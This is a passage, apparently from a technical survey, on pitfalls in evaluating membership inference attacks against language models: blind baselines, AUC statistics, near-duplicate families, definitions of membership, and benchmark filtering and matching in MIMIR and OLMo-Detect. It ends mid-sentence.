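All three methods are deliberately crude. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Routing Reveals Membership*, used a broader set of classifiers to check their fine-tuning texts. Besides a plain bag-of-words classifier, they trained one on single words and word pairs, and another on runs of three to five characters. Both used TF-IDF weights, which increase with a term's frequency in a text and decrease with the number of texts that contain it. Character runs capture split contractions, leftover markup and old spellings without anyone having to think of them in advance. A fourth classifier used hand-crafted surface statistics, which can include a text's length, punctuation and share of digits.

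An evaluator can also fine-tune a pretrained text encoder, such as BERT, to predict the labels. An encoder can pick up word order, topic and style, which word counts partly or wholly miss. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* takes a similar approach for images, with a linear classifier on the internal representations of a pretrained vision model. Emelyanov and colleagues prefer hand-made features, partly because neural networks exploit subtle spurious correlations. But that is an advantage in a blind baseline, which is meant to find any correlation that an attack could exploit.

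A pretrained encoder may have trained on the members. BERT's training data included Wikipedia, so a BERT classifier is not strictly blind on a Wikipedia set, and its score could contain some membership signal. The evaluator should use an encoder whose training data is older than both sets, or train a small one from scratch.

Readers should also check what a paper means by "blind baseline". *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses the term for a control model trained on other data.

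### What a blind score above chance means

If the blind AUC is clearly above 0.5, a classifier can partly predict the labels from the texts alone, and an attack could have obtained some or all of its score the same way. The evaluator therefore can't attribute the score to the target model's training, even when the attack scores higher than the blind baseline. On WikiMIA-2024-Hard, the attack scores 0.64 and Emelyanov and colleagues' blind baseline scores 0.577, but a better text classifier might also reach 0.64.

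However, a high blind score does not prove that the attack used the shift. The attack could have detected real traces of training, even if the dates alone would have given the same answer.

### The advantage of labels

Bag of words and greedy selection train on labelled texts from the set under test, while the plain loss and Min-K% use no labels. One could therefore object that the comparison is unfair, and that a win for a blind baseline shows only that a classifier trained for a particular set beats a general-purpose score.

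The date rule addresses part of this objection because it uses no labels either. It requires only the cutoff date, which anyone building a post-hoc set already knows, yet it beat the best attack on WikiMIA.

Labels also give little or no advantage when the two sets are alike. Meeus and colleagues trained the same random forest, with the same access to labels, on members and non-members from the random split of the Pile. The AUC was 0.497 for Wikipedia, 0.502 for arXiv and 0.507 for GitHub, and the highest among the seven sources was 0.551. The same classifier had reached 0.988 on WikiMIA. That high score therefore came from an existing difference between WikiMIA's two sets, which the labels helped the classifier find.

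Attacks that do consult the model provide related evidence. On the matched sets of OLMo-Detect, Shi and colleagues gave the CAMIA attack labelled examples of the same kind of text, and its AUC rose from 0.65 to 0.68. That only equals the score of the old zlib attack, which uses no labels. Another supervised attack, MIA-Tuner, scored 0.55. When Shi and colleagues increased the labelled share from 10% to 50% of the texts, CAMIA improved by another 0.04 to 0.06.

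The blind baseline is there to test the evaluation set, so a more capable classifier is better. The objection is correct that a trained classifier can exploit more of a shift than a label-free attack would, but this would matter only if the two were being compared as detectors.

### Why a score near 0.5 does not clear the set

A blind AUC is a lower bound on the shift because it reflects only the part that one classifier found. For example, Emelyanov and colleagues trained a classifier on image features such as texture and colour from the image set LAION-MI. It detected 1.11% of members at a 1% FPR, barely above chance, and they concluded that the set was mostly free of shift. Das and colleagues had detected 8.9% using the set's captions.

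The check is weakest when it uses the same features as the matching. Shi and colleagues matched OLMo-Detect's two sets by word frequency and then checked them with a bag-of-words classifier, which scored within 0.02 of 0.5 on every kind of text. This confirms that the selection worked, but the sets could still differ in word order, layout or argument, which neither the selection nor the classifier measured. A character-based classifier or an encoder would be a more independent test.

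Matching the sets on average can also leave differences among unusual texts. LAION-MI was built by training a classifier on the captions and keeping a subset that the classifier had difficulty separating. The two sets overlapped closely in a plot of their main directions of variation. But 0.30% of the members' captions contained a non-breaking space and none of the non-members' did, and a few other characters showed similar differences. Each of these characters is too rare to affect an average, but together with other short character sequences, they produced the 8.9%.

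AUC nearly conceals such a difference. For a rule that only says yes or no, with texts in the same group ordered at random, the AUC is

0.5 + (TPR − FPR)/2.

A blind rule with a TPR of 8.9% and an FPR of 1% has an AUC of 0.54, but it finds almost nine times as many members as guessing would at the same FPR. Because a blind AUC near 0.5 does not rule out a large difference from guessing at a 1% FPR, an evaluator who reports an attack's TPR at that FPR should report the blind baseline's TPR there too.

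### Why the blind AUC cannot be subtracted

Two quite different situations can produce the same pair of AUCs for an attack and a blind baseline, so subtracting one AUC from the other does not measure the model's contribution. Suppose the attack has an AUC of 0.92 and the baseline 0.76, a difference of 0.16. For simplicity, suppose also that all scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. A gap of d between the average scores of members and non-members then gives an AUC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

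| Situation | Gap in attack score due to training | Gap in attack score due to shift | Gap found by blind baseline | Attack AUC | Blind AUC | Attack AUC without shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training signal and shift | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Shift only | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

Subtraction gives 0.16 whether or not there is a real training signal, but on matched sets the attack would score 0.26 above chance with one and exactly at chance without one. Subtraction can therefore understate or overstate the signal, because AUCs are not additive and the attack and the classifier may respond to different parts of the shift. A shift can also lower an attack's score. On WikiMIA, subtracting the blind baseline's 0.988 from Min-K%++'s 0.839 gives a negative number, which is meaningless as an amount of leakage.

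Meeus and colleagues consider a weaker use of the blind score, as a minimum that an attack must exceed. They point out that an attack can hardly exceed a near-perfect blind score, so an evaluator might wrongly conclude that the model had memorized nothing. Exceeding a low blind score also proves little, because a stronger classifier might have set a higher minimum.

### How many texts the check needs

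If a score has nothing to do with membership, every ordering of the m members and n non-members is equally likely, and the standard error of the AUC is

√((m + n + 1) / (12mn)).

The table applies this to sets of equal size. The last column gives the true AUC that a test of that size would detect about 80% of the time if the evaluator calls any AUC outside the range in the middle column a shift.

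| Scored texts per side | Standard error | Range that contains 95% of chance results | True AUC detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.058 | 0.39–0.61 | 0.66 |
| 150 | 0.033 | 0.43–0.57 | 0.59 |
| 500 | 0.018 | 0.46–0.54 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.47–0.53 | 0.54 |
| 2,500 | 0.008 | 0.48–0.52 | 0.52 |

The claimed AUCs of many published attacks are between 0.55 and 0.60, so a blind test with 150 texts per side can easily miss a shift large enough to explain them. OLMo-Detect has 151 mathematical web pages per side, with a blind AUC of 0.52. Even if the classifier scored all of them, the true AUC could be anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.59, which includes the 0.57 that the better attacks average on these pages. Shi and colleagues' matching may well have worked, but the sample from this source is too small to confirm it.

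Only texts that the classifier scores while they are held out count towards m and n. Meeus and colleagues tested their random forest on 500 members and 500 non-members, all synthetic sequences from the same generator, so there was no shift to find. The AUC was 0.543, with a standard deviation of 0.037. Each 20% test part held only 100 members and 100 non-members, whereas cross-validation would have scored all 500 of each. For 100 of each, the formula gives a standard error of 0.041, so the AUC was only about one standard error above 0.5.

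Passages from the same book are not independent. BookMIA has 5,000 passages per side, which would give the AUC a standard error of 0.006 if they were independent, but they come from only 50 books per side. Treating each book as one observation raises the standard error to 0.058. The AUC of 0.803 with separated authors is still five standard errors above chance, so the conclusion holds, but an AUC of 0.55 on the same books would be within one standard error of chance.

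An evaluator who runs many checks should expect some AUCs to differ from 0.5 by chance. Tan and colleagues applied their four classifiers to twelve pairs of sets, with 1,500 or 2,500 texts per side, and the 48 AUCs ranged from 0.482 to 0.533. With 1,500 texts per side, the standard error is 0.0105, so the highest AUC is about three standard errors above 0.5. The largest of 48 independent results would usually be a little over two standard errors above 0.5, and would reach three only about one time in twenty. Tan and colleagues saw no systematic deviation, which is reasonable because they had shuffled the documents before assigning them. A small accidental difference would also matter little compared with the attack AUCs of 0.99 on some of the same sets.

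The formula is only approximate for cross-validation, where the classifiers share most of their training texts and the AUC tends to vary more than the formula predicts. The evaluator can avoid this problem by reassigning the labels at random, giving all texts from one book or author the same label, and rerunning the whole procedure a few hundred times. The evaluator then compares the real blind AUC with the range of AUCs from the shuffled runs.

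Estimating TPR at a low FPR requires many more texts than estimating AUC, because only the highest-scoring non-members determine the threshold. *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports that WikiMIA has 776 excerpts of 32 words, 542 of 64 words, 250 of 128 words and 82 of 256 words. If about half of each group are non-members, a 1% FPR allows three false positives at 32 words, two at 64, one at 128 and none at 256. A single recent page that reads like an old one can therefore change the reported TPR considerably.

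A threshold that flags 5 of 500 non-members as members has a measured FPR of 1%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. The interval narrows to 0.5% to 1.8% with 10 of 1,000, and to 0.8% to 1.2% with 100 of 10,000. An auditor who sets a threshold on 500 non-members and then applies it to 10,000 texts that the model never trained on could wrongly flag between about 30 and 230 of them.

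## Near-duplicates and paraphrases: when a non-member has partly been seen

When an auditor measures a false positive rate on one group of non-members, the rate applies only to texts that are similar, including in how much of their content the model trained on. Suppose an auditor sets a threshold on unpublished essays and then tests newspaper stories that are also absent from the training data. Newspapers print shortened agency reports and websites mirror one another, so the model may have trained on most of a story's sentences without training on the story itself, which raises the story's score. A blind baseline cannot detect this difference because it uses only the texts, and the difference depends on what else is in the training data.

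### How much of a held-out text is in the training data

Held-out texts from four other parts of the Pile have average seven-word overlaps between those of Wikipedia texts (32.5%) and GitHub code (76.9%). Duan and colleagues found 39.3% for arXiv papers, 41.0% for biomedical papers from PubMed Central, 62.3% for court opinions and 72.8% for generated mathematics exercises. The Pile's builders had already removed documents that appeared in both splits, so most of this overlap is ordinary repetition across different documents, such as quotations, stock phrases and copyright notices.

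Overlap is only a rough guide to how much of a text the model has trained on. A 100-word text has 94 runs of seven words. Changing one word in the middle breaks seven of them and leaves an overlap of 93%. Changing every seventh word breaks all 94, so the overlap falls to zero although 86% of the words are the same. Conversely, a non-member can have an overlap of 100%, because its runs may come from different documents.

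Repetition also makes the membership label uncertain. A benchmark labels a document a non-member because it is in the held-out split, but a training document may quote the 200-word excerpt under test word for word. The excerpt is then a member by the exact definition, and the benchmark's label is wrong. If the training copy differs by a curly apostrophe or a missing link, the excerpt is formally a non-member, though few people would say that the model had not trained on it. Settling such cases requires a search of the whole training set and a rule for how much difference counts. The evaluator can't do that search for a closed model.

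### Altered copies of members

Duan and colleagues tested membership inference on altered copies of texts the model had trained on. They made the copies in three ways: replacing 1, 10 or 25 random tokens with other random tokens, using BERT to replace 5% of the tokens with plausible ones, and having GPT-4 paraphrase the text while keeping its details. They then set thresholds using ordinary members and non-members and counted how many altered copies passed as members.

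Almost none did. The plain loss flagged no copy with random tokens at any threshold. The table gives the results for the other alterations at a threshold that flags 10% of ordinary non-members. (HackerNews is a discussion site for programmers.)

| Alteration | Source | Flagged by loss | Flagged by reference-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT replacements | arXiv | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| BERT replacements | Wikipedia | 2.3% | 8.2% |
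| GPT-4 paraphrase | arXiv | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4 paraphrase | Wikipedia | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4 paraphrase | HackerNews | 1.7% | 0.2% |

Duan and colleagues conclude that the attacks miss an important kind of leakage, since a paraphrase can reveal the same facts as the original. That is fair, but the results also reflect a distribution shift. If altering a text only erased the trace of training, the altered copies should pass about as often as ordinary non-members, which is 10% of the time. They pass far less often, so the alteration must also make the texts harder to predict. A random token is unlikely in any context, and GPT-4's wording may be less predictable than the original. To separate the two effects, an evaluator would need to alter non-members in the same way and compare the two altered sets.

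The result of zero for a single random token is odd. One very unlikely token among about 250 raises the average loss by roughly 0.05, plus its effect on the tokens after it, but losses vary between texts by much more than that. Some copies with one changed token should therefore still have passed, and I would want a replication before relying on this result.

### Separating the exact text from its family

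A near-duplicate family is a text together with its lightly altered copies. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, studied such families by varying two things independently: whether the exact text was in the training data, and whether at least one other member of its family was. That gives four conditions, which the first and second digits encode in that order:

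- 00: neither the exact text nor its family is present.
- 10: only the exact text is present.
- 01: only the family is present.
- 11: both are present.

The usual evaluation compares members with non-members when the training data contains no other versions of either. An auditor who wants to know whether a developer used one particular version of a much-copied story needs to compare members with non-members when the training data contains other versions of both. Comparing non-members that have other versions in the training data with non-members that have none shows whether those other versions alone leave a trace.

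A threshold that works in condition 00 is not guaranteed to work in condition 01. To prove this, let P₀₀ and P₀₁ be the shares of texts in those conditions that the test flags.

1. Calibrating on texts without families guarantees P₀₀ ≤ α, where α is the intended false positive rate.
2. The worst error rate over all absent texts is max(P₀₀, P₀₁), and nothing in line 1 limits P₀₁, which can be as high as 1.

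This holds for every score, including an ideal one. What remains to be measured is how large P₀₁ gets with real near-duplicates.

### News stories with syndicated copies

Liu and colleagues looked for natural families of near-duplicates in CC-News, a collection of web news articles. They cut the articles into 256-token passages and removed exact copies. They compared passages using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct five-token runs that two passages share divided by the number of distinct runs in either. They then picked 100 control passages without near-duplicates and 200 passages with them. For nearly all of the 200, the closest copy had a similarity of 0.5 or more.

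They then fine-tuned 128 copies of Pythia-2.8B, half with the families in the training data and half without. For each run, they randomly chose whether the data also contained a given passage itself. Pythia may have trained on some of these stories before, but because of the randomization, any such exposure affects the "present" and "absent" runs alike.

With no families present, the shadow-model attack LiRA separated present from absent passages almost perfectly. Liu and colleagues set its thresholds in these runs for a 1% false positive rate and applied them to runs with families. LiRA then flagged 99.70% of the absent passages and essentially all the present ones, so the ratio of its true positive rate to its false positive rate fell from about 62 to about 1. At a ratio of 1, a flag is no evidence that the exact passage was in the data.

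With a single loss threshold for all passages, also set for 1%, the figure was 61.01%. LiRA, the better attack, did worse, plausibly because it compares each passage's score with the usual score for that passage. A single threshold has to allow for passages that are easy for any model, so a moderate drop in loss often isn't enough to classify a passage as a member. With LiRA, even a moderate drop stands out, which makes the attack as sensitive to training on a copy as to training on the text itself.

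The control passages rule out a general calibration error. At a nominal 5%, the single threshold flagged 1.2% of absent passages without families and 88% of those with them. The next table compares all four conditions under that threshold and under a stricter one, which Liu and colleagues set using absent passages with families. The entry of about 0% is inferred from the row below it.

| In the training data | Flagged, threshold set without families | Flagged, threshold set with families |
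|---|---|---|
| neither | 5% | about 0% |
| exact passage only | 34% | 0% |
| family only | 88% | 5% |
| both | 99% | 17% |

A non-member whose near-copies are in the training data is flagged far more often than a member that appears there once, presumably because the data can contain as many as eight of those near-copies. Raising the threshold to bring the error rate on these non-members back to 5% makes the test useless for unduplicated members, and it finds only 17% of duplicated members.

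The same failure occurred on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned 96 GPT-2 models and tested 56 passages with natural near-duplicates, this time with thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate. The share of absent passages that LiRA flagged rose from 1.40% without the near-duplicates to 81.00% with them (95% interval 71% to 90%). The share was 1.9% for 32 control passages.

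Changing the score helps only partly. In repeat runs on CC-News at a nominal 5% false-positive rate, Min-K% flagged 97% of absent passages with families, Min-K%++ flagged 82%, and EZ-MIA, an attack designed for fine-tuned models, flagged 63%. Comparing each passage with paraphrased neighbours flagged 58%, compared with 99% for the plain loss on the same models. The copies lower the loss of the passage more than that of its paraphrases, so subtracting the neighbours' loss removes only part of the effect. The subtraction also weakens the signal that the auditor wants. With families present, the AUC for the exact passage fell from 0.90 to 0.58. The lowest rate, 37%, came from a different model, Qwen3.5-2B, with a lighter form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. That rate covers only passages whose closest copy had a similarity below 0.8.

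### What survives of the exact text

A text leaves a detectable trace in a language model even when the model also trains on copies of it. When a CC-News passage's family of copies was in the training data for every run, the AUC for detecting the exact passage was still 0.75, and it was 0.90 in a run that memorized more strongly. When Liu and colleagues added a ninth identical copy of a WikiText passage to training data that already contained eight, the AUC for detecting the ninth was about 0.87.

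The researchers also trained GPT-2 on news items in two ways, as a topic classifier and as a language model, with paraphrases of each tested item in the data. The AUC for the exact item was 0.53 for the classifier and 1.00 for the language model. They argue that a classifier needs only the right label, which it can already learn from the paraphrases, whereas each further pass over a sequence can still lower a language model's loss on that sequence.

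An auditor can use the trace only by finding the family of near-duplicates and reproducing it in the shadow models. Liu and colleagues varied how many of eight near-duplicates the auditor knew about, at a nominal 5%.

| Near-duplicates known | Absent passages flagged | Present passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 70% | 99% |
| 2 of 8 | 19% | 84% |
| 4 of 8 | 6% | 56% |
| 8 of 8 | 5% | 50% |

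Half the family was enough for calibration, but an auditor of a closed model doesn't know the family's size and therefore can't tell whether four known copies are half of it or a twentieth.

### Deduplication and paraphrase

Developers routinely remove near-duplicates before training, often with a cutoff at a similarity of 0.8, but passages below that cutoff can still overlap heavily. Two equally long passages with a similarity of 0.8 share about 89% of their five-token runs, and six isolated one-token changes to a 256-token passage are enough to lower its similarity to the original to just below the cutoff.

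Liu and colleagues removed every family whose closest copy reached a similarity of 0.8 and fine-tuned again. At a nominal 5% false-positive rate, the test still flagged 92% of absent passages whose closest copy was between 0.5 and 0.7, and 99% of those between 0.7 and 0.8. Before deduplication, it had flagged 80% and 88%. The researchers argue that removing the other families strengthened the effect, but the difference may be variation between runs, since a repeat without deduplication had already flagged 98% overall. The safer conclusion is that deduplication at 0.8 did not help these passages. It helped somewhat where it removed the closest copies, but the test still flagged 66% to 71% of those passages because less similar copies remained.

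To test whether shared wording or shared meaning was responsible, they replaced each family with eight machine-written paraphrases that had almost no five-token runs in common with the original. At a nominal 5% false-positive rate, the test then flagged 10% of the absent passages, compared with 88% for natural families under the same single loss threshold. Shared wording therefore accounts for nearly all of the effect when the model trains on each text once, but not when training is heavier. After GPT-2 had made several passes over a set of news items, a test using its loss detected the presence of a paraphrase family with an AUC of 0.89.

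Duan and colleagues' results on altered members seem to contradict this. Those texts were also absent from the training data but had near-duplicates in it, yet the attacks flagged fewer of them than of ordinary non-members. Three differences probably explain the result. First, the alterations made the texts less natural, whereas an edited news story is as natural as the original. Second, Duan and colleagues tested pretrained models, on which the same attacks barely detect even unaltered members. Third, they applied one threshold to all texts, while LiRA compares each text's score with the score it gets when the training data contains no copies of it, so generally awkward texts aren't penalized.

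### How far the fine-tuning results carry

All the CC-News and WikiText-103 figures come from fine-tuning on small collections, where training on a passage once lowers its loss a lot. In pretraining, a passage is a tiny part of hundreds of billions of tokens. On the Pile, Duan and colleagues' attacks mostly had AUCs below 0.6, and where training on the exact text hardly changes the score, training on one or two copies should not change it much either. But a popular text may have hundreds of copies in a web crawl, far more than the eight in these experiments. The 99.70% is therefore not an estimate for commercial models. It could be far too high for an obscure blog post and about right for a famous speech. The two-line proof still applies, because it doesn't depend on how the model was trained.

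The overall false positive rate of an audit also depends on how common families are. If a share p of the non-members have a near-duplicate in the training data, it is

(1 − p)P₀₀ + pP₀₁.

With p = 0.1, P₀₀ = 0.01 and P₀₁ = 0.997, this gives a false positive rate of 0.009 + 0.0997, or about 10.9%. In an audit of 10,000 texts of which 100 are members, the test would wrongly flag about 1,080 texts, compared with 99 at the intended rate of 1%. Even p = 0.01 doubles the intended rate to 2%. An auditor can rarely measure p but can consider which kinds of text are likely to have copies. Agency reports, press releases, song lyrics, software licences and popular recipes nearly always have them.

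### Opposite effects on a benchmark and an audit

Near-duplicates of non-members produce false accusations in an audit with a fixed threshold. In a benchmark, they make the scores of members and non-members more similar, which can hide a real signal. On CC-News, the loss had an AUC of 0.87 when no passage had a family, but 0.69 across all four conditions together, although neither the attack nor the effect of training on a passage had changed. On the Pile, when Duan and colleagues kept only non-members with an overlap of at most 20%, AUCs rose on every source they tested this way, though partly because such texts are untypical of their source.

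Near-duplicates of members, by contrast, make detection easier, because the model trains on much the same words several times. In the CC-News table, 34% of members with no family were flagged, compared with 99% of those with one. A similar difference appears in pretraining between the two versions of Pythia, one trained on the original Pile and the other on a deduplicated copy. For the largest model, the reference-model attack on Wikipedia had an AUC of 0.639 on the original version and 0.579 on the deduplicated one.

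An evaluation that uses famous, much-copied texts as members will overstate how well an attack finds ordinary ones. Much of the extra detection also doesn't depend on the exact text having been in the training data, since the attack flagged 88% of passages with a family of near-duplicates even when the passages themselves were absent.

### What should count as a member

The 88% is an error rate only if a text must match the training data exactly to count as a member. If near-copies also count, most of the same flags are correct. Researchers disagree about which definition to use, and the choice should depend on the claim the test is meant to support.

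Liu and colleagues keep the exact definition of membership because disputes about provenance and licences can depend on one particular version of a text. Suppose a developer has licensed a report from a news agency, and a newspaper claims that the developer also took the newspaper's own edited version. Finding that the model trained on some version of the report does not settle that claim. The exact definition also avoids arguments over how similar two texts must be, and anyone with the training data can check it. Its weakness is that changing one character turns a member into a non-member, and a test on the model alone will often fail to tell the two apart.

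Liu and colleagues accept this consequence and advise auditors to report error rates for all four conditions, and to give no verdict on the exact text if they can't rule out near-duplicates. The auditor can still report that the model trained on the family, which the loss detected on CC-News with an AUC of 0.98. Proof about the exact version would require the training data itself, signed records of its contents, or access logs.

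**Membership within a neighbourhood** means that a text x counts as a member if the training data contains any text within a distance r of x. The argument for this definition is based on privacy, since a model that reveals a medical record in different words still exposes the patient's information. Duan and colleagues give the example of an internal note about a product launch in the second quarter of 2025, where any paraphrase that keeps the date leaks the important information.

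The distance is hard to choose. One version counts two texts as neighbours if they share a single 7-gram. Held-out Wikipedia texts in the Pile have an average overlap of 32.5%, so this version would probably make nearly all of them members. Current attacks also don't measure this kind of membership, as the low scores of the GPT-4 paraphrases show.

*What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) describes a further problem. Someone can plant texts on the web that a developer later collects in good faith, and these texts reverse the test's result for a target text without changing its correct label under the chosen definition. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-6.9B for one pass on 100,000 Wikipedia passages and 500 texts from another source (the members), and held out 500 more from that source as non-members. They replaced one training text per member and ten per non-member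 with planted texts. The table gives AUCs for the reference-model attack on AI4Privacy, a dataset of texts with personal information.

| Definition of a neighbour | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|
| shares a 7-gram | 0.647 | 0.089 |
| similar meaning (cosine similarity of embeddings at least 0.9) | 0.632 | 0.281 |
| edit distance at most 48% | 0.642 | 0.337 |
| exact match only | 0.625 | 0.022 |

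An AUC of 0.089 means that the test ranks members below non-members more than nine times out of ten. Mangaokar and colleagues also prove a trade-off involving the test's advantage, which is the average score of members minus that of non-members. The advantage without planted texts plus the advantage with them is at most δ, where δ measures how imperfectly the planted texts imitate the effect of the texts they stand in for. If the imitation is perfect, δ is zero and the advantage with planted texts is at least as far below zero as the advantage without them is above it, so a more accurate test fails more badly. The AI4Privacy results fit this, since the reference-model attack was the most accurate of the five before poisoning and the worst afterward under every definition.

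Exact matching had the lowest AUC of all, so this is not a reason to return to it. Under the exact definition, though, an adversary can only create false positives, because a text counts as a member only if it is itself in the training data. A neighbourhood definition also allows false negatives: a training text that shares one 7-gram with the target and little else keeps the target labelled a "member", while the model learns almost nothing about the target from it. The experiments cover fine-tuning only, and all five attacks were weak from the start, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.65. The adversary also has to know the target text in advance. Liu and colleagues' natural families are in some ways more worrying, because they produce false positives without an adversary.

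**Near-verbatim membership.** In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) count a sequence of a fixed length as a member if the training data contains a sequence of the same length within a stated tolerance ε of it. With ε = 0, this is exact membership. Near-verbatim membership is formally another neighbourhood definition, but a much narrower one. In one of their experiments on books, they allowed up to five token edits in a 50-token passage. They argue that a model trained on a near-copy has trained on the content, and that differences in tokenization or minor wording don't matter. That seems right to me for claims that a model has memorized a passage.

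The definition is also stricter about non-members, since a passage counts as one only if the training data has no near-copy of it. Some recent work treats extraction as unreliable evidence of memorization because models can complete texts they never trained on. Cooper and colleagues reply that some of those texts had near-duplicates in the training data and so were never true non-members.

The same objection applies to part of Liu and colleagues' result, depending on how the copies differ. Seventeen isolated changes reduce the similarity of two 256-token passages to about 0.5, but that is only about three changes per 50 tokens, well within a tolerance of five. If the second passage copies two thirds of the first and replaces the rest, the similarity is also 0.5, but the replaced third has no near-copy, so an auditor who scores that third has found a real non-member, however similar the full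 passages are.

Cooper and colleagues regard near-duplicates among non-members as fairly benign, but they are writing about the comparison texts that set the threshold, so their view doesn't necessarily conflict with a false positive rate of 99.70%. To test *The Hunger Games*, they used a later novel from the same series as the comparison, and that novel repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had almost certainly been trained on. Passages like these raise the threshold, so the test misses some memorized text but produces no additional false positives. False positives arise when the text under test has near-duplicates in the training data and the comparison texts have none. An auditor can reduce both errors by choosing comparison texts that people have copied about as often as the text under test.

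Near-verbatim membership doesn't settle the newspaper's dispute over its own edited version, and it doesn't cover paraphrases that leak private facts. It also requires an approximate search of the training data, which is slower than an exact search and impossible for outsiders when the data is secret. The result depends on the passage length, the distance measure and the tolerance, so an evaluator has to report all three. For example, a 50-token passage with four changed words counts as a member at a tolerance of five edits but as a non-member at a tolerance of two.

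## Filtering and matching the two sets

Evaluators usually deal with partly seen non-members by removing them. An evaluator who has the training data checks each held-out text against it and discards those that share too many word sequences with it. This makes the labels cleaner, but only the members are still a random sample. If the discarded texts had anything else in common, filtering introduces a distribution shift between two sets that random sampling had made comparable.

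### MIMIR and its two filters

Duan and colleagues ran into this problem with MIMIR, the benchmark they used for their experiments on the Pile. For each source, they drew 1,000 members from the training split and 1,000 non-members from the test split. They used only documents of more than 100 words and cut each to at most 200 words. They then filtered the non-members at two strengths. The mild filter discards a text if more than 80% of its 13-word sequences occur in the training split, and the strict filter discards it if more than 20% of its seven-word sequences do.

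Meeus and colleagues trained their word-count classifier on the raw split and on both filtered versions. The table lists its AUCs, with the sources ordered by how much their held-out texts overlap with the training data.

| Source | Average seven-word overlap | Blind AUC, no filter | Blind AUC, mild filter | Blind AUC, strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | low | 0.551 | 0.525 | 0.539 |
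| Wikipedia | 32.5% | 0.497 | 0.516 | 0.580 |
| arXiv | 39.3% | 0.502 | 0.501 | 0.730 |
| PubMed Central | 41.0% | 0.481 | 0.508 | 0.783 |
| Generated mathematics | 72.8% | 0.503 | 0.499 | 0.799 |
| GitHub | 76.9% | 0.507 | 0.679 | 0.860 |

Under the strict filter, the blind AUC rises with the overlap in every row. Web pages share few long phrases, so the filter removes few of them. Ordinary GitHub files share copyright notices, function definitions and HTML tags with many others, so even the mild filter removes ordinary files and keeps unusual ones.

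Suppose code files are split at random into members and held-out files, and 80% of the files in each set have a copyright notice. The filter then discards 90% of the held-out files with a notice but only 40% of those without one. Out of 1,000 held-out files, 80 with a notice and 120 without one remain, so the notice now appears in 80% of members and 40% of non-members. A rule that predicts "member" whenever a file has a notice has an AUC of 0.5 + (0.8 − 0.4)/2 = 0.70.

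The attacks also perform better after filtering. The next table gives Duan and colleagues' AUCs for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on the five sources where they compared the filters.

| Source | Plain loss, mild filter | Plain loss, strict filter | Reference-model score, mild filter | Reference-model score, strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.516 | 0.574 | 0.582 | 0.644 |
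| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.666 | 0.579 | 0.677 |
| arXiv | 0.527 | 0.787 | 0.555 | 0.715 |
| PubMed Central | 0.506 | 0.780 | 0.559 | 0.595 |
| GitHub | 0.678 | 0.878 | 0.559 | 0.615 |

With the mild filter, GitHub was the only source on which any attack on this model exceeded an AUC of 0.6. Duan and colleagues suspected that this was because of the filter, not because code is easier to attack. The blind classifier's result supports them, since its AUC on GitHub is 0.679 and the plain loss attack's is 0.678. With the strict filter, the zlib score reaches 0.908 on GitHub, compared with 0.860 for the blind classifier, and Min-K% reaches 0.792 on PubMed Central, compared with 0.783 for the blind classifier.

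The strict filter also moves the reference-model score from best of the five attacks to worst on both arXiv and PubMed Central, compared with the mild filter. Duan and colleagues think the surviving outliers are also hard for the reference model, so subtracting its loss cancels much of the advantage that the other attacks gain. They recommend testing new attacks alongside both a score that corrects for difficulty and one that does not, because a large disagreement between the two can reveal an unintended shift.

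The strict filter was not proposed as a way to build benchmarks, and it came with a warning that it moves the test away from the standard membership game. A rise in AUC after filtering isn't even clear evidence that overlap makes detection harder, because the filter removes partly seen non-members and keeps outliers, and each of these raises the AUC.

Meeus and colleagues suggest using the mildly filtered version without GitHub. On the other sources, its blind AUCs are all between 0.49 and 0.53. But much of the overlap remains, so the model has still seen parts of the non-members.

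### Choosing members to resemble the survivors

OLMo-Detect, released in October 2026, combines a strict overlap filter with a second selection. After filtering the non-members, Shi and colleagues search the training data for members that resemble the ones that are left. This requires a model with completely public training data. OLMo 2 qualifies at every stage: pre-training, mid-training (a shorter phase on better data) and post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions. The procedure for each kind of text is as follows:

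1. Find non-members from the same source as the training data. Some sources have held-out files. For others, Shi and colleagues use what remained after OLMo 2's developers had taken their share.
2. If the developers kept only texts above a quality threshold, take non-members from just below it and members from just above it.
3. Discard every non-member with 20% or more of its 13-word sequences anywhere in the model's training data. An index called infini-gram, which can count sequences of any length in trillions of words, makes this search possible.
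4. Sample the remaining non-members up to a budget of about 217,000 tokens.
5. Select an equal number of members with nearly the same total length and with similar word frequencies and, where the texts have timestamps, similar dates.

The second step matters because the documents left over after quality filtering are the ones the filter rejected. OLMo 2's web pages are the top tenth of a larger collection, as ranked by a small text classifier, and the lowest score among them is 0.01811. A randomly chosen reject would be a much worse page, but the non-members that Shi and colleagues chose have an average score of 0.01809, just below that minimum. For questions and answers from Stack Exchange, the developers required at least three votes for the question and five for the answer, and the non-members missed one of these requirements by a single vote. Regression discontinuity designs also compare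 cases on either side of a cutoff.

Sampling the web pages at the threshold guarantees that a blind rule can separate members from non-members perfectly. The quality score depends only on the text, so anyone can run the developers' classifier and predict "member" when the score is at least 0.01811. The two sets differ in average quality by 0.00002, which is far too little to matter to an attack that averages token probabilities. But the word-count classifier had an AUC of only 0.49 on these pages, even though the quality score separates them completely.

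### Simulated annealing

The last step is an optimization problem, because no one can try every possible subset of the training data. Let A be the current selection of members and B the fixed set of non-members. Shi and colleagues minimize

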